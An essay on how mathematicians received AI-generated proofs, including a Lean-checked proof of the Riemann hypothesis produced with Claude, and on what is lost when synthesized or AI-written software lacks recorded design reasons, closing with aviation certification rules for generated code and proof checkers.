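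Bessis's claim that such code adds nothing also seems too strong. Gauss proved a general theorem about modular forms, the functions Viazovska used to build her own. The human team had wanted this theorem for its own sake, although the packing result didn't strictly require it. Bessis accepts that unintelligible proofs may have some value. He expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib and a second layer of correct but unread results, which he calls "Mathslop".

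### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 5, Avigad wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that he found mathematicians' responses to AI on two prominent blogs generally positive and encouraging. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts the next day, and the reception was much less friendly.

Kevin Buzzard's figure of about 45 percent with Lean code is roughly 325 papers, while his figure of 290 counts theorems. The two are compatible because OpenAI often wrote several papers about one result. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in the 719 papers that remained after OpenAI withdrew three. About 38 of the 290 theorems have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly 250 for which a successful check would establish the theorem in the title. For the other results, readers still had to rely on the written argument or a partial check.

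McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* downloading all the Lean proofs in the release and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. This partly meets Buzzard's request for systematic testing, but it can't show whether the Lean statements match the papers.

DeMillo and Lipton call the manuscripts pollution, and Sophie Huiberts calls them "easy rejects". She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to the field to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and to improve on earlier authors' poor explanations of important ideas. She says OpenAI did neither, and that it gave poor credit for ideas, split its results over too many papers, and published arguments that are "fiendishly hard to parse". She also mentions errors and missing code, but most of her complaints would apply even to a correct paper.

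She writes that an expert who prompts a model for a result takes on the same duty and can then meet it, so she doesn't object to the use of AI as such. She adds that OpenAI scooped its own customers, some of whom had already found results with ChatGPT and were writing them up properly. Her claim that experts would soon have found similar results anyway is less convincing, because her examples support it for only a few of the hundreds of problems in the release.

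### Three results on one day

On November 20, mathematicians working with AI released three major results at once. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had a part in all of them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them by how "digested" they were:

| Result | What people could read | What Tao thought was still missing |
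|---|---|---|
| Euler equations: a smooth flow without friction can break down in finite time | A human-readable proof | Nothing he mentioned |
| Navier–Stokes equations: the same for a flow with friction | A paper whose general strategy is clear | A proper, professionally written proof |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code and a short note | The strategy of the proof, as well as a written version |

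All three came with Lean code, so the differences in the table have little to do with how well a computer had checked them.

In September, Tao (2026) had worried that the problem of whether such flows can break down would no longer lead to further advances if an AI system settled it in the wrong way. A solution would have little direct effect on weather forecasting, because engineers and meteorologists already know well what their simulations can and can't do. Mathematicians valued the problem for the ideas they hoped to find while working on it.

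The Navier–Stokes proof turned out better than the Riemann proof, in which experts could recognise far less. It starts from a computer-built approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had expected that this approach might work, so they could recognise the strategy even before anyone had written the paper up well.

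### The Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which has a finite value when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except s = 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. The generalized hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

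Alpöge, who had worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, released a four-page note and, by Fukui's count, 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* report that Alpöge guided the model through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of its October results from a single prompt. The note credits Claude with an important choice in the argument, and McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

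Alpöge said he released no paper because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought would be inappropriate to post. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the page count a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, still far more than anyone would read.

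### How the Lean community checked it

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Volunteers had gone through the four questions Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

The statement was the easiest part, because Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement of it. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so it assigns some number to ζ(1), although the sum above is infinite there. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the danger of this in an early version. If Lean's value for ζ(1) had happened to be 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and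 the formal hypothesis would have been false only because of Lean's convention. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

Dozens of people then compiled the code, and all got the same exported proof. To check that it proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Finally, Lean's official kernel checked the exported proof, as did several other checkers, including con-leche and a second checker with a soundness proof, con-ron. The export contained no code that could run, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checkers.

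Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled everything himself, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and ran a separate kernel. He also linked the result to inequalities about ordinary whole numbers, using equivalences that others had formalized separately. One of these goes back to Jeffrey Lagarias, who showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ

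Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. A reader who doesn't trust Lean's definition of the zeta function can look at this inequality instead, since a mistake in the definition would probably have made the translation into this inequality fail.

On the same day, Torres writes, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. The correctness of Masullo's proof, which he had written for human readers, was in doubt by the evening,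 while the Lean community had certified Alpöge's unreadable proof by the next day.

### From certificate to explanation

Fukui reports that on November 25 a rewrite of the same theorems appeared with a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. By the next day it had passed independent checks with six kernels. Anyone who wanted to study the proof now had far less code to read, although it would still fill thousands of printed pages.

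Written explanations were less advanced at the end of November. One, a 265-page working guide to the argument for the zeta function, reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove them. AI agents had also produced a commentary on the compact edition, but no human had refereed it. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals.

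Tao's first impression was that the argument used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of deep links between number theory and other fields. He expected it to take some time to digest. Buzzard took the theorem's truth for granted but complained, in a remark McBurnett quotes, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years.

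These mathematicians want an understanding that the first proof of a theorem often fails to provide. McBurnett quotes a lecture from the summer in which Tao argued that mathematics should reward people less for being first and more for digesting proofs, so that a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Cutts (2026) makes a similar point in *AI is turning math into a science*, writing that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, but now a machine may do the observing while people try to make sense of what it finds.

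### What mathematicians withheld

Some critics would not call the result a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By this definition, Alpöge's files are not yet a proof. The Lean community and Tao used the word "proof" without hesitation.

The disagreement is about the word "proof", and it is no reason to expect a zero off the critical line. The stricter definition is also awkward, because the Lean files could become a proof without any change in their logic if the Polymath project succeeds and people come to understand the argument in them. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem in November and that mathematicians are still working on an explanation.

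Alpöge had not written a paper on the Riemann proof, so no journal had one to referee or refuse. This may matter for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis because, as Fukui explains, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui thinks these rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. Publication has never guaranteed acceptance. For example, a journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem in number theory, in 2021 although Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a serious gap, and most mathematicians still don't accept the proof.

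The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as a separate library that depends on Mathlib. They had good reason to keep it out of Mathlib itself, at least in its original form, because adding all 17 million lines would have made Mathlib about ten times as large, with most of it unread.

Their statement congratulates Alpöge and doesn't mention Claude. This may just follow custom, but a human author is also useful. Tao was glad that mathematicians at least had one they could ask for help digesting the proof, and Huiberts regretted that OpenAI's release had no such person. Reviewers of AI-written software also wanted someone who could explain a change. Alpöge can only partly fill this role, since by his own account he had not mastered the mathematics around the argument when he released it.

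## What is lost when no person made the design decisions?

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof in November and wait for somebody to explain it, because a proved theorem never needs repairs, but a controller usually does. Over its working life, the owner replaces sensors, tightens rules and finds new uses for the machine, and each time an engineer has to decide what to do with the software. To know what she can safely change, she needs the design intent, because the proof shows only that the present design meets the present specification.

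Suppose a controller waits two seconds before it starts a motor. An engineer who wants a faster machine has to know whether the wait protects the motor or is left over from an older model. If the motor begins to overheat, knowing the reason for the wait may help her find the fault. A colleague who wants to reuse the code with a larger motor also needs to know the reason, so he can work out whether two seconds is still enough. The code contains only the number, and if an algorithm chose it, there may be no such reason.

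### A pump that changed its habits

Suppose a pump fills a town's water tank from a well. The town uses one unit of water an hour and the pump adds two when running, so the level rises by one each hour the pump is on and falls by one each hour it is off. An engineer specifies that the level must stay between 2 and 8. The pump must also never run dry, so it has to be off whenever a sensor shows that the well is low. She assumes that the well is low for at most one hour in any 24, because no controller can fill a tank from an empty well.

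A synthesis tool returns a controller that fills the tank to 8, lets the level fall to 3 and then starts filling again. If the well is low just as filling should start, the level drops to 2 and then recovers, so the controller is correct.

Nobody asked for this pattern, but the operators see it every day and come to depend on it. The pump is off for five hours at a time, so the maintenance crew cleans the intake filter after it stops, which takes three hours. The tank fills up about every ten hours, so the operators set an alarm that sounds if 15 hours pass without the level reaching 8, which would suggest a leak or a worn pump.

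Then electricity becomes expensive between 17:00 and 18:00. The engineer adds the requirement that the pump be off during that hour, and runs the tool again. The new controller turns the pump on when the level is 5 or lower and off when it is 6 or higher, except that it keeps the pump off when the well is low or electricity is expensive. Here is an afternoon and evening with each controller:

| Hour starting | Old controller: level | Pump | New controller: level | Pump |
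|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 8 | Off | 6 | Off |
| 13:00 | 7 | Off | 5 | On |
| 14:00 | 6 | Off | 6 | Off |
| 15:00 | 5 | Off | 5 | On |
| 16:00 | 4 | Off | 6 | Off |
| 17:00 | 3 | On | 5 | Off |
| 18:00 | 4 | On | 4 | On |
| 19:00 | 5 | On | 5 | On |
| 20:00 | 6 | On | 6 | Off |
| 21:00 | 7 | On | 5 | On |
| 22:00 | 8 | Off | 6 | Off |

The new controller meets every requirement, but the tank never reaches 8. The alarm sounds until somebody disables it, and after that nobody will get a warning about a real leak. The crew takes out the filter when the pump stops, and an hour later the pump starts again. The motor now starts about 11 times a day instead of two or three.

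The added requirement didn't force any of this, since the new controller would have met the old specification too. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that different synthesis procedures fill in the unspecified parts of a design differently. Updating the tool alone could therefore change how the pump behaves.

The proofs for the two controllers establish the same things about the water level and the well. Neither proof covers the five-hour rest, so an operator who studied both would not learn that her routine was about to fail.

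If a person had designed the first controller, she might have explained in her notes that she let the tank fill up, rather than hold the level near the middle, to spare the motor frequent starts. Whoever made the later change would then have known what to preserve. For the synthesized controller, an engineer could honestly record only that the requirements fix the permitted levels and the rule about the well, and that the tool happened to choose the rest. Even this record would have helped the operators, who could have asked for a guaranteed rest period before planning their work around it.

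### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify its design, and find a good way to change the program to meet a new demand.

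His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group received the full code, written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, it several times proposed additions that ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and would have ruined the compiler's structure. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Later, other programmers took over without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

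Naur also describes a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation but still kept having difficulties, which the original programmers could easily resolve.

He concluded that nobody can write such a theory down completely. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and a new team cannot revive it from the documents alone.

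Two cases are weak support for the claim that documentation must always fall short. Naur complains in the same paper that nobody had tested programming methods in proper controlled experiments, but he had no such test of his own view either. It is easier to accept his remark that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, some of which damage the program. The pump is an example.

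By Naur's definition, a synthesized controller is dead from the start. The engineer who wrote the specification has part of a theory, since she can explain what the sensor measures and why the tank must not overflow, but nobody can justify the five-hour rest. That gap matters less for changing the controller than Naur's argument implies, because she can change the specification and run the tool again without understanding the old design. It matters more for diagnosing faults, because operators who see the pump start at an odd moment can't call anyone who knows whether it should.

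### Documenting a design as if it had been rational

Parnas and Clements were more hopeful about documents in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). They agreed that nobody derives a software design step by step from its requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during the work, and designers make mistakes and reuse favourite ideas from earlier projects. They advised writing the documents that a perfectly rational process would have produced, and correcting them whenever the design changes. They compared this to mathematicians, who publish a polished proof and leave out the tortuous way they found it.

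Although an ideal process would not need such a record, they also said designers should write down every alternative they rejected, and why, so that a maintainer can look up the reasons years later.

As evidence that the effort is worthwhile, they cite a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and engineers used it to help describe what a change must alter and what it must leave alone. This counts against the idea that documents are bound to fail, although Parnas had helped write this one and it covers requirements more than the reasons behind the code.

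Synthesis comes close to the process that Parnas and Clements thought impossible, because the tool derives the design from the requirements. But the rejected alternatives are missing, because the tool doesn't compare acceptable strategies by anything the operators care about, such as wear on the motor. Parnas and Clements tidied up decisions that people had made, whereas anyone who wrote a similar account of the pump's five-hour rest would have to make up the decision.

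### How well people know code that AI wrote for them

Hardly anyone has studied what happens to synthesized controllers in later years, but recent experiments have examined code from language models. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java themselves and produce another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

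| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error | Average time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 s | 24 min 41 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 s | 14 min 31 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 s | – |

Participants knew their AI-written code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Ten admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one said, "That's a problem for my future self." Using AI saved participants ten minutes and added only about half a minute to the search for errors. On this evidence, using AI seems worthwhile, but each task was a single function, and participants searched for errors in the same session. Some expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

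Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying result with a larger task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, they asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students used an AI agent that edited their files. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users did better on the task but scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on questions about their own code.

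All the students then added features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete code. When the researchers adjusted for that head start, the students who had used the agent did worse. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them without reading them, but they had also known more at the start, and each of these groups had only six or seven people.

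The main counterevidence comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others, who had never seen the code, then extended the result without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second one took or how good the new code was.

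These results are compatible. Everyone in the second half of the experiment by Borg and colleagues was new to the code, and the AI-assisted code was apparently as easy for them to extend as the rest. AI use seems instead to reduce the number of people who already know the code. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so AI-assisted code may be different now.

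Developers have begun to call this loss of understanding cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources about it. The writers of these sources describe gaps in understanding that go unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until somebody has to change or explain the program. The researchers looked for sources that discuss the problem, so the review can't show how common it is.

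In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes a student team from a course she taught. By week eight, simple changes kept breaking the team's product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". She advises teams to write these down when they make a decision, because recovering them later is hard and sometimes impossible.

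### Human designs lose their reasons too

Comparing a synthesized design with a human one is unfair if the human designer is still available and remembers every decision. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, examined 63 changes to five widely used Java projects and read everything the developers had written about them. The developers had stated the goal of 61 changes but explained why the change was needed for only 34. They had mentioned alternatives for nine changes and constraints on the solution for none.

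Even when developers had recorded a reason, they had often put it in an unexpected place. For one change to OkHttp, a library for web connections, they wrote in the message attached to the code only that it drops support for a protocol feature. They had described the reason, an Android bug that could crash programs, in two separate bug reports.

Records of large decisions have gaps as well. Many teams keep numbered notes on their architecture. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) searched such notes for earlier decisions that later ones depended on. In a publishing system for GOV.UK, the British government's website, the ninth note records a decision to store every revision of a document in the application's own database. That decision depends on the choice of a local data store in the second note, which the ninth never mentions. Of 58 such dependencies,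 16 were missing from the later note. The harm may be small, because the researchers found only two or three decisions still marked as valid after the team had replaced something they depended on. However, they searched for unmentioned dependencies in fewer than half of the cases.

The owner of a twenty-year-old controller whose designers have retired may have neither the reasons for its design nor a precise specification. A synthesized controller at least comes with its specification, which can't fall out of date as comments and manuals do, because engineers change the controller by changing the specification. Parnas and Clements wanted requirements to be free of design decisions, and by that standard the specification is a good record of intent.

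On this view, the pump's operators relied on something that nobody had promised them. If the rest period matters, the engineer should add a requirement that the pump stay off for at least three hours each time it stops. Every later controller will then leave time for the filter, and the proof will cover that requirement.

This is good advice, but people often don't notice which habits they depend on until they lose them. Requirements also need their reasons written down. If the town buys a filter that takes ten minutes to clean, an engineer who finds the three-hour rule in the specification can't tell whether she may delete it unless a note beside the rule mentions the old filter.

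### Regenerate or repair?

Regenerating a design can also be safer than patching it. Suppose the engineer had edited the old pump controller by hand to pause the pump during the expensive hour. On some days the level would reach 3 at exactly 17:00. The pump could not start, so the level would fall to 2, and if the well was low at 18:00, it would fall to 1. A test would probably miss this coincidence, but a synthesis algorithm accounts for every combination.

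Naur gives some support to regeneration. He advised a new team to throw away a dead program's text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would take no more work than reviving the old program, and possibly less. But he wanted the team to solve the problem themselves, because that is how they would build a theory. Rerunning a tool teaches them little. Storey suggests that teams have an AI agent reimplement a feature differently to help rebuild their understanding, but she doesn't report a test of this.

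How much understanding a team needs depends on how long the software has to last. The blog post *Canonization and the Overhang* defends disposable code, because a team may have to put a program into use to learn whether the idea was any good. Software that others will build on needs the extra work that Mathlib's maintainers require for proofs. A pump controller is somewhere in between, because operators build routines around its behaviour even though nobody builds on its code.

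Some synthesis methods try to get the safety of regeneration without unnecessary changes. The explainable synthesis of Baumeister and colleagues repairs the existing controller with as few changes as possible. For the pump, a small repair would pause filling during the expensive hour and start it at level 4 instead of 3. The pump would then rest for four hours, which is enough for the filter, and the tank would still fill often enough to avoid setting off the alarm. But such a method counts changes to the controller without measuring how they affect people's work, and a single changed step could remove the long rest while ten others might go unnoticed.

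### Recording choices and reconstructing reasons

AI systems can also list the design decisions they made that the request left open. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has a language model go through generated code and name each of these decisions, along with a realistic alternative. For example, when asked for a login system, a model may protect passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The developer can change that entry in the list, and the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it.

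In a collection of 180 programming tasks, the code contained 3.8 such design decisions on average. The best combination of models scored 0.816 out of 1 at listing these decisions, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false entries. When the description also had to name the same decision as the reference list, the best score was 0.66. The tool changed less code than other ways of regenerating it, but had trouble when one change required others. It records only what the model chose. The alternatives are those a model could think of afterwards, and nothing shows that it weighed them while writing the code.

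Other systems search for reasons in what people have written. Argus, a tool built by Sun and colleagues, found 93.2 percent of the sentences that gave a goal, a need or an alternative, but nearly half of the sentences it picked out contained none of these. It then writes a short summary of what it finds. Twelve programmers who tried the summaries said the summaries helped them understand unfamiliar changes, but the study did not measure whether the programmers then made better changes themselves. Sandulu and colleagues found that an AI model could recover about 85 percent of the dependencies between decisions, but about a third of its suggestions were wrong. Engineers can check such suggestions against the original documents.

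Checking is much harder when the AI itself supplies the reason. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' arguments for 100 real design decisions with those of human experts. The models produced 63 to 72 percent of the experts' arguments, but only about 27 percent of the models' arguments matched one from an expert. Most of the others were helpful, and at most 3.2 percent were potentially misleading. The models were old, such as GPT-4, and current models would probably do better.

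These figures are more reassuring about whether a decision is sensible than about why it was made, because a good argument for a decision may have played no part in making it. If asked why the pump rests for five hours, a model might well answer that the rest protects the motor from frequent starts. The rest does have that effect, but that is not why it is in the design, and an engineer who believed the explanation might refuse a useful change in order to protect a decision that nobody had made. Storey warns that AI-written explanations can replace real understanding with "the appearance of understanding". A team also can't count on an AI to understand the program for it, since *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code too.

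For a synthesized controller, engineers can avoid some of this guesswork. The engineer can find out whether the specification requires the long rest by asking the tool for a controller that sometimes rests for less than three hours. If the tool finds one, the specification doesn't require the long rest, which may disappear the next time anyone runs the tool. She could check the operators' other habits the same way before installing a new version, and either turn the ones they need into requirements or warn them that the others may change.

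## What do certification rules and professional duty require?

The engineer with the water pump could find out which of the new controller's behaviors the specification required, and then decide whether to install it. On an airliner she could not decide this alone, even if she had no doubt about the proof. Her company would have to show the authorities specific kinds of evidence before the software could fly, and a proof supplies only some of that evidence.

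### The rules for aircraft software

Companies usually seek approval for aircraft software by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A company may use another method if EASA approves it and it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

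The number of DO-178C objectives that software must meet depends on how much harm a fault could do. The levels range from E, where a fault can't affect safety, to A, where it can cause the loss of the aircraft. Level A has 71 objectives, and 30 of them require an independent check by someone other than the developer or by a tool that does equivalent work.

Engineers begin with high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. They must also keep records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Refinement often adds behavior that the high-level requirements don't include. Engineers must record this behavior as a derived requirement, give the reason for it, and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who may see a danger that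 a programmer would miss.

Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code these tests run, which is called structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Gaps in coverage can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

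The two related documents that matter most for machine-generated designs are DO-330, a separate standard on tool qualification that other industries can also use, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. According to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, formal analysis may meet all the objectives for verifying the finished executable except the tests on the real hardware.

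Structural coverage doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run the code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four activities that replace it:

| Activity | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Cover | They have verified every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs |
| Complete | The requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and the input conditions for all outputs |
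| Dataflow | No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on |
| Extraneous code | All code corresponds to a requirement |

DO-333 requires a review or another non-formal analysis to find extraneous code. No practical tool can find all such code, and DO-178C doesn't accept a tool that misses some of what it is supposed to find.

### A function that chooses a pump

Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, and a synthesis tool has to write the function that decides which one runs. The input d is true when the aircraft needs hydraulic pressure, and h₁ and h₂ are true when there is no known fault in pump 1 or pump 2. The outputs r₁ and r₂ start the pumps, and w turns on a warning. There are three low-level requirements:

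1. If the aircraft needs pressure and at least one pump is healthy, exactly one pump runs, and it is a healthy one.
2. If the aircraft doesn't need pressure, neither pump runs.
3. If the aircraft needs pressure and neither pump is healthy, neither runs and the warning is on. Otherwise the warning is off.

The tool returns this function, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

r₁ = d ∧ h₁

r₂ = d ∧ h₂ ∧ ¬h₁

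w = d ∧ ¬h₁ ∧ ¬h₂

There are only eight combinations of inputs, and the function meets the requirements in all of them. Here are the four in which the aircraft needs pressure:

| Healthy pumps | What the requirements allow | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Either pump, but not both | Runs pump 1 |
| Only pump 1 | Pump 1 | Runs pump 1 |
| Only pump 2 | Pump 2 | Runs pump 2 |
| Neither | No pump, with a warning | Runs no pump and gives a warning |

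This function could easily pass ordinary testing. Four tests are enough to cover the formula for r₂ at level A, and the function passes all of them. In one, the aircraft needs pressure and only pump 2 is healthy, so pump 2 runs. Each of the other three changes a single input, and pump 2 stays off. In the test where both pumps are healthy, pump 1 runs, which meets the requirement that exactly one pump runs.

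A reviewer who traces the code to the requirements might also miss the problem. The condition ¬h₁ appears to implement the first requirement because it stops both pumps from running at once. But it also gives pump 1 permanent priority, which no requirement mentions.

The check for completeness is more likely to stop the function. As Moy and Ledinot explain, engineers at Airbus manually check that the formal requirements specify the value of each output in each condition. The pump requirements don't specify r₁ or r₂ when both pumps are healthy. Here the rules for proofs are stricter than the rules for tests.

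To continue, an engineer has to decide what should happen and add a requirement. If she keeps the tool's choice, "when both pumps are healthy, run pump 1" becomes a derived requirement and needs a reason. "The tool picked it" would not help the safety assessors, who have grounds for concern. Suppose that a pump's faults show up only when it runs, and that an idle pump breaks about once in 100,000 hours. If pump 1 always runs, pump 2 may sit idle until the maintenance crew tests it, say every 1,000 hours. When pump 1 fails, pump 2 will have gone 500 hours without a check on average, so the chance that it is already broken is about

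500 / 100,000 = 0.5 percent

If the pumps instead swapped roles after every ten-hour flight, the average would be 5 hours and the chance would be 0.005 percent. The tool's choice therefore makes a pump failure about 100 times more likely to leave the aircraft without pressure.

The engineer can add a requirement that the pumps alternate, then run the tool again. With so little code, the remaining reviews would be quick. They would be much slower for the 15-state program that Acacia+ produced for an arbiter with three processes, because reviewers would have to relate each state to requirements that don't mention any of the states.

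### Proofs and generators that earned credit

Airbus began moving formal verification from research projects to its software teams in 2001. It used a method called unit proof to replace some unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. In unit proof, as Moy and Ledinot describe it, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as formal conditions on each function's inputs and outputs, then programs the function in C. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the conditions.

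The older standard, DO-178B, did not provide for replacing unit tests with proofs, so Airbus had to agree on this with the certification authorities as an alternative method. The company also analyzed the compiled code to make sure that the compiler had preserved the proved properties. It kept the integration tests and had someone independently check for unreachable code. Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier.

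SCADE shows how a company can get certification credit for generated code. Engineers draw a controller as block diagrams and state machines in a language with a precise meaning, and a generator called KCG translates the drawing into C. Airbus has used SCADE for flight control software. KCG is qualified for level A, so its users don't have to check the C against the drawing or test it unit by unit. To get it qualified, its developers had to build and verify KCG about as rigorously as flight software. Users still have to verify the drawing, which contains the engineer's design decisions.

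Dassault Aviation combined a qualified generator with proofs on its Falcon business jets. Its engineers had been arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred conditions in the flight control model. Dassault replaced this work with proof tools, proving about 85 percent of the conditions with one method and the rest with another. Setting up the analysis took roughly a person-month, about as long as one round of the manual work, so Dassault saved time only when it repeated the analysis for later releases.

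Daniel Kästner and colleagues reported in 2018 that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen had used the verified compiler CompCert to compile control software for emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. The software was certified under the nuclear standard IEC 60880, with CompCert's proof counting as evidence for the translation from C to assembly language. The proof doesn't cover the last steps to machine code, so the team checked those with a separate tool and also ran test suites.

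### A fixed generator and an AI model

AdaCore explains that under DO-330, a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or eliminates some of the required work and nobody verifies its output. TQL-1, the strictest of the five tool qualification levels, is for tools that could put an error into level A software. TQL-5, the least strict, is for tools that can't insert an error but might fail to detect one.

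KCG suits this scheme because it is an ordinary program with a limited task. Its developers can specify how it must translate each kind of block and then verify that it does.

An AI model that writes code is much harder to qualify. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, slides for a workshop on safety-critical software, objects that AI results are probabilistic, while qualification depends on predictable tools. Randomness may be the easier part of the problem, because a company could freeze a model and fix its random choices so that the same request always produced the same code. But nobody could specify beforehand the right code for every possible request, or trace the model's behavior through its billions of numerical weights to requirements.

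Tool qualification applies only to a particular use in a particular project, and engineers have to assess the effects of any change to the tool. A company that switched to a newer model every few months would have to repeat this work each time.

### Would it be enough to qualify the checker?

A company can avoid qualifying the AI model by verifying what it produces. EASA (2026) wrote in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". The proof checker would then need qualification, because engineers rely on it to detect errors. TQL-5 would be enough if the checker replaced only the work it automates. For level A or B software, it would need TQL-4 if engineers also used its results to justify skipping other work. Both are far less demanding than TQL-1, which a code generator for level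 A software needs.

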